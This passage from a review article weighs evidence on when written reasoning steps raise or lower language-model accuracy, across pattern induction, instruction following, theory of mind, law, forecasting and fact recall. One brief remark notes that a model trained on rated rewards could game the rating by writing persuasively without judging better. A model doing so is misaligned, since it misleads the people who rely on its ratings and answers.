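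The human parallel failed for the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues offer a different reason for each. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, while models' training text contains a great deal of it. In the cup task, people do better when they imagine the tilting, but models lack the motor experience this draws on, so written steps had no such advantage to disrupt. In the apartment task, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to choose from memory, whereas the models had over six times as many statements in the prompt. The models used their steps to add up scores for each apartment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% on the clearest choices, as the storage account would predict.

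These reasons are plausible, but the second condition requires judging what limits a model, which is easier after seeing the results. Familiarity with logic, for example, doesn't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 5 points on the largest set of contradictions. Liu and colleagues also concede that they may have removed the original difficulty when they adapted the tasks.

Choosing tasks this way found losses more efficiently than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues checked their 50 comparisons against 100,000 random samples drawn from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues, and no sample had a larger average loss. But the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

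### Patterns, instructions and labels

Written steps often lower accuracy when a model has to learn a pattern from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets with 8,594 items in total. Each prompt gave pairs of inputs and outputs, such as grids of symbols before and after a transformation, and asked for the output of a new input. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, this lead grew as they raised the number from 3 to 15.

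These tasks have exact rules, and direct answering beat chain-of-thought by the largest relative margin on the purely symbolic ones. A symbolic task therefore may not gain from chain-of-thought if the model has to discover the rule itself. Longer reasoning didn't produce a clear gain either. On three of the datasets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, against 26.5% for direct answering by DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Two smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7% and 13.5%.

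Written steps can also make a model worse at following instructions about the form of its answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or no commas. They scored only the final answer, and 13 of 14 models did worse when reasoning first. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. All the models also did worse on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with requirements that depend on one another.

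Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that written steps helped with some requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. The losses came when a model planned the content and overlooked a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. The size of the loss on IFEval varied even among strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.0 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.3.

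Differences in training between two models may explain much of a large loss reported on simple sentiment labels. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared models in 504 configurations, including on deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The largest loss on that task was 19.9 points of F1, a score that balances missed and false positives, and it came from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 when the prompt had no examples. With the best number of examples, both scored 99.3. In seven other models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, reasoning raised the score in 9 of 14 comparisons, and no score changed by more than 2.2 points. Reasoning mostly raised scores on finer emotion labels.

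Huang and Wang also read the reasoning and found that models sometimes looked for small faults in a clearly positive review, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict because of them. This resembles the weighing of considerations in the deliberation account, though here it had a bad outcome. But they don't count how often this happened, and the small changes in the switchable models suggest that it was rare or that other corrections offset it.

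On character-level tasks, the accuracy lost to written steps can depend heavily on the prompt. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 400 English and 400 random strings read the same forwards and backwards.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% | 3.6 |
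| One | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

All the answers were readable, so formatting doesn't explain the result. Another open model, Gemma4-31B, scored almost the same in both modes on the four easiest of the benchmark's six tasks. Larni and colleagues caution that switching reasoning on also changes the prompt template and the output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written steps.

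Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, tested whether models can predict which wrong answers students choose, using records from 5,000 students working on 3,395 mathematics problems. Of four models, the "Thinking" variant of Qwen3-Next-80B was the least accurate, at 20.5%. The same variant was the best at judging which of two problems better separates strong students from weak ones, although its 46.9% accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that it overthinks concrete predictions, but a ranking of four models can't establish that. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly reports that extended thinking helped with commonsense questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some about everyday physics.

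### What could cause a loss

The storage account by itself doesn't predict that written steps will lower accuracy, and neither does the extra-computation account. A model that doesn't need the stored steps could ignore them and still give the correct answer it would have given directly. So where a loss is real, writing the steps must interfere with something that direct answering does well.

Written steps may lower accuracy because the model puts a rule into words and then sticks to it, even when the prompt contains better evidence. The vehicle task supports this most clearly, because GPT-4o stalled at exactly the score the obvious rule would give. When Liu and colleagues told it to focus on the licence plate, it learned the full list in 11 of 30 trials. When they told it instead to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions,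 the written steps no longer lowered accuracy, and GPT-4o got every label right on the second pass in all 15 trials, as it did with direct answering.

Similar advice helped much less in the grammar task. GPT-4o reached only 68.4% when told to look at pairs of neighbouring letters. It may not have been able to do this check reliably in words, or the rule it wrote may not have been the main problem.

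*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a similar failure in web search. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes settled on a prior belief and wrote a query to confirm it, while the same system without reasoning sent a neutral query and found the answer. These individual cases show only that the failure occurs.

Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could find a rule and whether they could apply the correct rule once they had it. Finding the rule was consistently harder. On MiniSCAN, where the task is to translate phrases into an artificial language, the models both found and applied the rule correctly on only 5.3% of items, but their chain-of-thought answers were right on 16.7%. Many correct answers therefore came with a wrong rule, probably because the models were still picking up the pattern from the examples without stating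 it.

Another explanation is that the steps put more distance between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text grew from about 150 to 1,200 tokens. They also moved the model's real steps in front of the examples. Accuracy rose substantially, even though the reasoning was still in the prompt. This is hard to explain if the wording of the rule causes the entire drop in accuracy.

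Distance can't be the whole cause either. Moving the steps to the front still left accuracy below that of direct answering, and on two datasets irrelevant text did less harm than real steps even when it was longer. In the vehicle task, better instructions eliminated the loss even though the steps remained. Extra text is also not always harmful, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained from filler on competition mathematics, as described earlier. Extra text may matter most when the answer depends on comparing many examples in the prompt.

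Li and colleagues found a related effect in instruction following. When models had reasoned first, their attention to the words stating the requirements was lower while they wrote the final answer. This is a correlation, and one result conflicts with the idea that more text lowers accuracy. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review its reasoning and draft adds more text, but it raised the IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.6%, slightly above the 86.5% for direct answering. The same method did not improve results on ComplexBench.

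Finally, early mistakes may carry forward. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it answers directly, but when it reasons, it writes ten steps that are each 98% reliable. If every step depends on the previous one and the model never corrects itself, its reasoning will be right only about 82% of the time. The palindrome results fit this pattern. With four examples, reasoning lowered accuracy on true palindromes from 90.8% to 77.3%, while accuracy on the other strings stayed near 100%. One miscopied letter is enough to make a true palindrome look false but will rarely make another string look like a palindrome. But this doesn't explain why reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples.

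The effect of reasoning length provides more general evidence that errors accumulate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that attributes this curve to errors at each step, but itself proposes limited attention capacity as the cause, which is closer to the distance explanation. Models also tend to write more on questions they find difficult, so length and failure can be correlated without one causing the other. Limiting the length is a better test of whether it causes failures, and *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that doing so reduces failures on theory-of-mind tests.

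When a model carries an error forward or commits to a rule it has stated, it is using what it has written. Both cases fit the storage account if we add that a model may rely on its text even when it could answer better without it. Accuracy can also fall because the written steps put distance between the question and the answer. This can happen without the model relying on the text, since reciting a sonnet before answering can lower accuracy even though the sonnet stores nothing useful.

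## Turning reasoning on and off in models trained to reason

The surveys and direct tests above mostly concern models prompted to reason step by step. In models trained to reason, the steps might help on tasks where they did not help prompted models. For example, if training taught these models to deliberate, reasoning could improve their judgements about humour or law as much as their algebra.

### Three ways to measure the effect

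Many studies compare a reasoning model with a different model that has no reasoning training. The two usually also differ in size, training data and age, any of which can affect accuracy. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested models on 201 Japanese riddles. The 19 reasoning models solved about 19% of them, and the 16 other models about 9%. But newer models also scored higher, and reasoning models tend to be newer, so age may explain much of the difference.

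*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first concluded that reasoning training made models worse at giving emotional support, because three reasoning models scored about two points lower than chat models. It withdrew the claim after 11 comparisons with reasoning switched on and off within the same model showed no effect.

Switching reasoning on and off in a hybrid model removes these differences, though uneven training and a changed prompt template can still distort the result. With reasoning off, the model can also still write steps in its visible answer instead of answering directly, which would make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is.

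Researchers can also train two copies of a small model on the same questions, one on answers with reasoning and the other on answers without, so that the copies differ only in what they learn to write. But both copies learn by imitating a larger model, which is not how developers usually train reasoning models, and the copy that learns to reason is trained on far more text.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

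In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) compared different models on 23 tasks, nearly all with 200 questions. Each task is a harder replacement for a similar one in an older benchmark, on which the best models had scored above 90%. The researchers kept raising the difficulty until two Google models, one of them a reasoning model, both scored below 70%.

The reasoning model o3-mini, set to high effort, averaged about 54% across the tasks, while GPT-4o averaged about 23%. The published overall scores are further apart, at 44.8% and 6.0%, because they are harmonic means, which drop sharply if the score on any one task is very low. The table shows the six largest gains, the six smallest and one in between.

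| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects of one type in a long list | 6.5% | 90.0% | 83.5 |
| Finding a meeting time in several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% | 68.5 |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5% | 73.0% | 67.5 |
| Reconstructing a damaged table and calculating from it | 0.5% | 59.5% | 59.0 |
| Tracking objects whose properties keep changing | 0.0% | 56.5% | 56.5 |
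| Sorting words by an altered alphabet, or finding errors in a sort | 22.0% | 77.5% | 55.5 |
| Choosing films that a group would like | 61.0% | 84.0% | 23.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 51.7% | 58.3% | 6.6 |
| Learning the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples | 15.5% | 17.0% | 1.5 |
| Answering compound questions about sport | 25.0% | 26.5% | 1.5 |
| Judging what caused an event | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0.0 |
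| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% | −7.0 |
| Recognising sarcasm in Reddit replies | 38.5% | 24.0% | −14.5 |

All six tasks with the largest gains require the model to keep intermediate results or follow a changing situation. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain most on formal problems and have made little progress on humour, sarcasm, common sense and causation. With 200 questions per task, the loss on cartoon captions could be due to chance, but the loss on sarcasm is probably too large for that.

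GPT-4o was probably writing steps too, since another general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote about seven times as much on these tasks as on the ones they replaced. The gaps in performance therefore reflect the advantage of a model trained to reason over one that reasons in the ordinary way, plus the effects of any other differences between the two. They don't measure what a model gains by writing steps rather than answering directly.

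Soft tasks also gained little from a larger model. When Kazemi and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite, the gains on humour, common sense and causation were again among the smallest. These tasks may therefore be hard to improve by any means, perhaps because their answer keys are partly a matter of opinion. On the causal questions, the six best models all scored between 52% and 54.5%. On sarcasm, however, Flash beat Flash-Lite by 10.5 points, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both scored well below GPT-4o.

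DeepSeek-R1's scores also show that a task can require storing intermediate results and still not gain from reasoning. R1 scored 76.5% on counting objects but 0% on the calendar and changing-properties tasks. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below the level of guessing came from models that ran out of space before giving a final answer. On the film-choice task, R1 scored 59.5%, slightly below GPT-4o, so o3-mini's gain there may have little to do with reasoning.

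These scores come from models available in early 2025. Later models have replaced them, so the table is a guide to which tasks gained from reasoning, but not to which are still difficult.

### Matched students

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, removed most of the differences between models. They had one large hybrid model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with reasoning on and off, which gave 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained small models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other, and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

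Reasoning helped most in mathematics and on open-ended tasks, where the model writes its own answer. On both, a 3-billion-parameter student model trained on reasoning came close to a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. The gains were smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, which tested common sense, elementary science and miscellaneous knowledge. On these questions, students with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters did about as well when trained on plain answers.

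When the researchers varied the share of reasoning in the training data, accuracy on general multiple-choice questions stopped rising once reasoning made up a quarter of the data, but accuracy on open-ended mathematics kept rising until reasoning made up all of it.

The storage account predicts the gains in mathematics, but the gains on general open-ended tasks are harder to explain this way. Those tasks were two sets of reading questions and the instruction-following test IFEval, none of which obviously needs a long chain of results. The answer format itself may matter, although the free-response tests of prompted models gave little sign of this. The students trained on reasoning may also have learned more from the large model because its reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as its plain ones.

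*Scale or Reason?*, a later version of the study, extended the tests to 18 benchmarks and compared the two kinds of training at equal compute. The extra compute needed for longer reasoning answers could instead go towards a larger model trained on plain ones. In most cases, the larger model was at or near the best accuracy for the compute it used. Reasoning matched it only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a mixture with 25% to 50% reasoning data gave most of the benefit with much less compute.

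A bigger model using the same computation can therefore achieve part of the gain from reasoning, so a gain measured at fixed model size overstates how much the written steps themselves contribute. The study's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and accuracy without reasoning was already levelling off at the larger sizes.

### Emotion labels and theory of mind

Among tasks that require no calculation, labeling fine-grained emotions shows the clearest gain from reasoning. Huang and Wang had the same seven switchable models from their film review tests, described above, choose among 27 emotions for short social media posts. They tested each model without examples and with its best number of examples. Reasoning raised the score in 12 of the 14 comparisons, by an average of about four F1 points, and lowered it in the two comparisons with the smallest model.

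Huang and Wang argue that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing subtle cues, as the deliberation account would predict. They also claim that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows, but their own comparisons of reasoning on and off don't show a steady rise. Reasoning helped in 9 of 14 comparisons with two labels, 6 of 14 with five and 12 of 14 with 27. The largest gain, from 22.0 to 38.0, came from Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model that did unusually badly with reasoning off and no examples. When given examples, it scored 35.0 with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on added only 8.8 points. Reasoning may have partly made up for a poor grasp of what the labels meant.

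Two studies from 2026 disagree about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that reasoning helped Claude when a familiar problem had an unfamiliar twist. In one such problem, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

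On 14 such questions, Claude earned 10 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. It got perfect scores on classic false-belief stories in both modes. On longer stories about who believes what, reasoning raised its score from 92% to 100%. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of social understanding. The differences come from very few questions, which the researchers wrote and scored themselves. Claude's reasoning often listed what each character had seen and been told, which looks more like keeping a record than weighing considerations.

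*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports no consistent advantage for reasoning models on three larger test sets. HiToM tests reasoning about what one character thinks another thinks, with up to four levels of nesting. ToMATO covers the mental states of people in conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table shows the results for two hybrid models.

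| Test set | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

The gains and losses don't follow a clear split between formal and soft tasks. HiToM, the closest of the three to a formal puzzle, had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Both models gained on ToMBench, which asks about emotions and desires.

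A limit on output length may explain some of the losses. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. At about four characters per token, the cap would cut a response off at around 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning off. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, which could have the same cause if the cap applied to it.

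Asking for steps also helped on HiToM, where it raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a general model, from 66.5% to 72.3%. So both studies are compatible with the view that a moderate amount of writing helps a model track who believes what. Their results differ mainly on what happens when the model writes much more.

### Law, economics and forecasting

Legal cases combine stored facts with judgement. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading and broke each into about 43 items, such as when the inside information arose, who knew it and what the penalty was. They measured how many of the experts' items a model's analysis contained, and had DeepSeek-R1 grade its logic.

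DeepSeek-R1 covered 65.8% of the items, and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, covered 65.7%. For logic, R1 scored 94.8 out of 100 and V3 scored 80.0, but R1 graded its own work. Legal experts agreed with R1's grades on 88% of a sample of 380 analyses, but the grades could still be biased towards R1's own style. The comparison also doesn't show whether written steps work better than direct answers, because every model was prompted to give its full reasoning.

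Yu and colleagues also told the models to follow an order of analysis set by legal experts. This raised GPT-4o's coverage from 66.1% to 71.8% but lowered R1's from 65.8% to 58.6%. Grades for logic fell for five of the seven reasoning models. The experts who read the outputs found misapplied provisions and invented content, and thought the imposed order had disrupted the models' own way of working. If the steps only stored results, a sound order of analysis should do little harm. But V3 lost coverage too, so the disruption isn't limited to reasoning models.

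On a graduate economics exam, models that reason by default did better overall than other models, but a red herring did them no less harm. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 60 tasks to 38 models, with and without the red herring, and scored 45,402 responses. A model that weighed each consideration should discard an irrelevant one more often, so this result counts somewhat against the deliberation account. However, the study again compares different models, and those without separate reasoning could still reason in their visible answers.

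Forecasting shows small gains from reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models compared research ideas and predicted which would succeed. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3's accuracy by about five points. GPT-5 improved when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, and improved by less from medium to high. Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning training, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when asked to write out steps before answering. Some of these differences may come from formatting. On a second test set, Qwen3 scored 2.7% with reasoning off, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Llama appears to gain from reasoning on that set.

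### Which kinds of reasoning go with correct answers

The written reasoning can also show whether a model does anything like deliberating, and whether doing so helps. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models worked with text and others with images. They then compared the accuracy of responses with and without each behaviour.

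Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often than comparable models without reasoning training. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. But these behaviours did not reliably indicate a correct answer. In the text models, accuracy was 12 points higher when a response contained a correction, only one point higher when it considered alternatives, and 14 points lower when it expressed doubt.

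Hard questions could cause both doubt and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared responses to the same problem, using eight responses from one small model to each of 250 mathematics problems. With reasoning on, accuracy was 27 points higher when the model corrected itself, five points higher when it considered alternatives, and one point higher when it expressed doubt.

Across the text models, confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was associated with a difference of about 80 points. This figure probably overstates the link, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so its labels for confidence may partly reflect whether the responses were right.

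These results give mixed support to the deliberation account. Revising is associated with correct answers, but comparing options barely is. In mathematics, though, revising often just means correcting a wrong step, which a model can do because it can read the step it wrote. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses that contained a detected flaw, compared with 17.8% for the other models. On the logic questions of LogiQA 2.0, reasoning models did so in only 11.1% of such responses, compared with 24.5% for the other models.

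### Whether training explains the pattern

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. A program can easily check a sum or run a piece of code, but nothing comparable exists for a joke or a legal opinion, so developers have focused reasoning training on mathematics and code. This may be why the gains cluster there. If so, the pattern would be weak evidence about what written steps can do, and a model trained as intensively on humour might gain as much from reasoning about it.

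This kind of training can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted models of 2022 to 2024 showed much the same pattern before such training was common. However, their training data probably contained far more worked mathematics than step-by-step judgements about jokes.

The matched students provide a better test because Boizard and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on them, and the general training questions covered common sense and general knowledge as well as mathematics and code. Reasoning still helped least on general multiple-choice questions. However, the students were trained to imitate Qwen3, whose common-sense reasoning may itself have suffered from training that favoured mathematics.

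Among student models trained only on mathematical questions, those trained on reasoning outperformed those trained on plain answers from about 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, from 7 billion on general multiple-choice questions, and at 14 billion on general open-ended tasks. So training on mathematical reasoning can help with other tasks if the model is large enough, which the simplest form of the training explanation does not predict.

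*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* proposes a related cause that operates while the model is writing. In mathematics a model can check each intermediate result, but in theory of mind it has little to check against, so long reasoning may amplify mistakes and overwrite a correct first impression. This explanation fits open questions about why someone smiled, but it fits HiToM, where long reasoning did the most harm, much less well. The HiToM stories state who moved what and who was present, so the model has facts to check against.

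The most direct test is to train models to reason on soft tasks and see whether they improve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* comes close to this test, since no formal procedure can determine which research idea will succeed. A small Qwen3 model trained to answer directly scored 63.4% on the second test set. Four versions trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, and two of them scored lower than the direct-answer model. The best version gained only about four points, even though its reasoning had been trained on this task.

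*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* cites a similar result on theory of mind from Lu and colleagues, in which small models trained with reinforcement learning could perform worse than models trained directly on the answers. Both results are evidence against the training explanation, but they come from small models and few tasks.

Forecasting and theory-of-mind questions also have answers that can be checked. For a task without such answers, the reward has to come from a person's or a model's rating of the response, and the model being trained can raise that rating by writing more persuasively without judging any better. DeepSeek-R1's high marks for its own legal analyses show how hard it would be to tell persuasive writing from better judgment.

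## Recall of single facts, where there are no steps to carry out

Two studies from early 2026 found that reasoning models recall many more isolated facts when they write before answering. This is the strongest exception to the pattern. When a model is asked who wrote a certain book, or which label a singer records for, it has nothing to calculate and no situation to track. On the storage account, it should therefore do as well answering directly as it does after writing. The surveys' small average gains on knowledge benchmarks had seemed consistent with this.

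### Up to a hundred answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues asked three hybrid models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, the same questions with reasoning on and off. The questions were closed-book, so the models had no documents or search. They comprised the 1,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and a sample of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about a product's maker, an artist's music label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

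The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2 of 100 samples. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, but its pass@10 is about 19% and its pass@50 about 75%. A large k therefore shows whether the model can produce the answer at all. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, the scores with reasoning on and off would converge as k grew.

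Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Models that were better at recalling facts directly gained less.

More varied guessing could raise pass@k without better recall, since a hundred different guesses at a year would usually include the correct one. But it wouldn't explain why ordinary accuracy also rose, and the four kinds of EntityQuestions have too many possible answers for guessing to work well.

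SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that need several steps and those that require reasoning. About 90% of its questions need only one step. Questions with either label gained no more than the rest, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the gain on them could have been zero. On the storage account, they should have gained more, because a two-step question has an intermediate fact to hold. But few questions have either label, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

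### "Let me think." in place of the reasoning

To test whether extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

The model may have had extra training in reasoning mode. To control for this, the researchers kept reasoning on but wrote "Let me think." only once. The longer filler did consistently better, so the mode can't explain the whole gain.

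On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler peaked near 2,048 tokens and declined at 4,096 and beyond. No length of filler matched real reasoning over the whole range of k, but filler came close when the model gave a single answer. In a separate analysis of slightly fewer questions, accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, only one or two points higher than with filler. Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy may therefore not depend on what the model writes.

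In one example, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, it answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase. A one-year difference in a single example could easily be luck.

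### Filler text in other models

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues noted, drawing partly on tests by Lanham and colleagues, that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks when given filler tokens, such as repeated dots, before answering. Some newer models do benefit from filler.

Brauer and colleagues put filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. Some of their tasks combine recall with arithmetic, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Others give all the values in the prompt, as in a chain of equations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

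| Study | Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Five to seven nested operations | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% |
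| Baherwani and colleagues | Five to seven nested operations | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Multiplying four-digit numbers | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% |

The gains vary with the model, the task and the filler. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 gained from almost every kind of filler. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the filler sequences that lowered its accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. The largest reported gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is less certain because the researchers had to rely on the model to write the filler.

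Brauer and colleagues also tested what the model does at the filler positions. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the hidden states at the dots from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th place to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. So the model can look up a fact and hold it at the dots without writing it down. When it failed to add two facts correctly, both facts could usually still be read from the hidden states at the dots, but their sum was missing.

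Filler can help even when the model can't use it for extra work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without solved examples and blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. Some of the gain remained. The extra positions may change how the model spreads its attention. This could also explain part of the benefit of repeating "Let me think.", since repeating the phrase adds more positions than writing it once.

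The benefit of filler tokens also doesn't seem to be general. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what recent models can do without chain-of-thought, found almost no effect from them when it pooled its benchmarks. Repeating the question gave moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models, which suggests that these models benefit more from rereading the question than from filler.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions when characters such as spaces or dashes come before the answer, mostly in smaller models. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of character and length, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

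### Related facts as cues

The models' reasoning on these questions rarely contained logical steps. Besides listing candidate answers, it mostly recalled related facts or described a search. To test factual priming, Gekhman and colleagues had a stronger model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts already in the question and any statement that presented either the correct answer or the model's own answer as the answer to the question. They put the remaining facts in the prompt and asked Gemini-2.5-Flash the question again with reasoning off. A control prompt contained a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length.

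The facts helped much more than the control text and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. The model did better still when the researchers kept reasoning on but replaced the reasoning text with the facts. On EntityQuestions, the model then matched its performance with full reasoning, using far less text.

The facts might still have given away the answer, because the filter kept statements that mentioned it in another context. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than meaningless text. The benefit may have shrunk partly because the answer no longer appeared in the prompt, and partly because the stricter filter also removed useful facts that happened to mention it.

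Their main example is less convincing. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered wrongly. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and got the answer right. With reasoning off but the first nine kings supplied, it again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. But the question asks for a position in a sequence, so the model can work out the answer by listing the kings in order, and the storage account can explain the result. A question about a singer's label is a better test because the singer's other albums don't logically determine the label.

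In such cases, the written fact has useful content, but no later step takes it as an input, so it isn't an intermediate result and the storage account doesn't cover it. If that account were widened to include any text that later tokens use, it would hardly predict which tasks should gain. The finding doesn't support the deliberation account either, because the facts helped even when the model couldn't weigh them in writing.

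Filler and facts each recovered much of the gain on their own, so they probably help with many of the same questions, and their shares of the gain can't be added together. Gekhman and colleagues claim that priming accounts for most of the benefit. That claim fits their results over many samples better than their results for a single answer, where filler alone came close to full reasoning.

Answers were correct less often when the reasoning contained a false fact. A model with web search checked each fact separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

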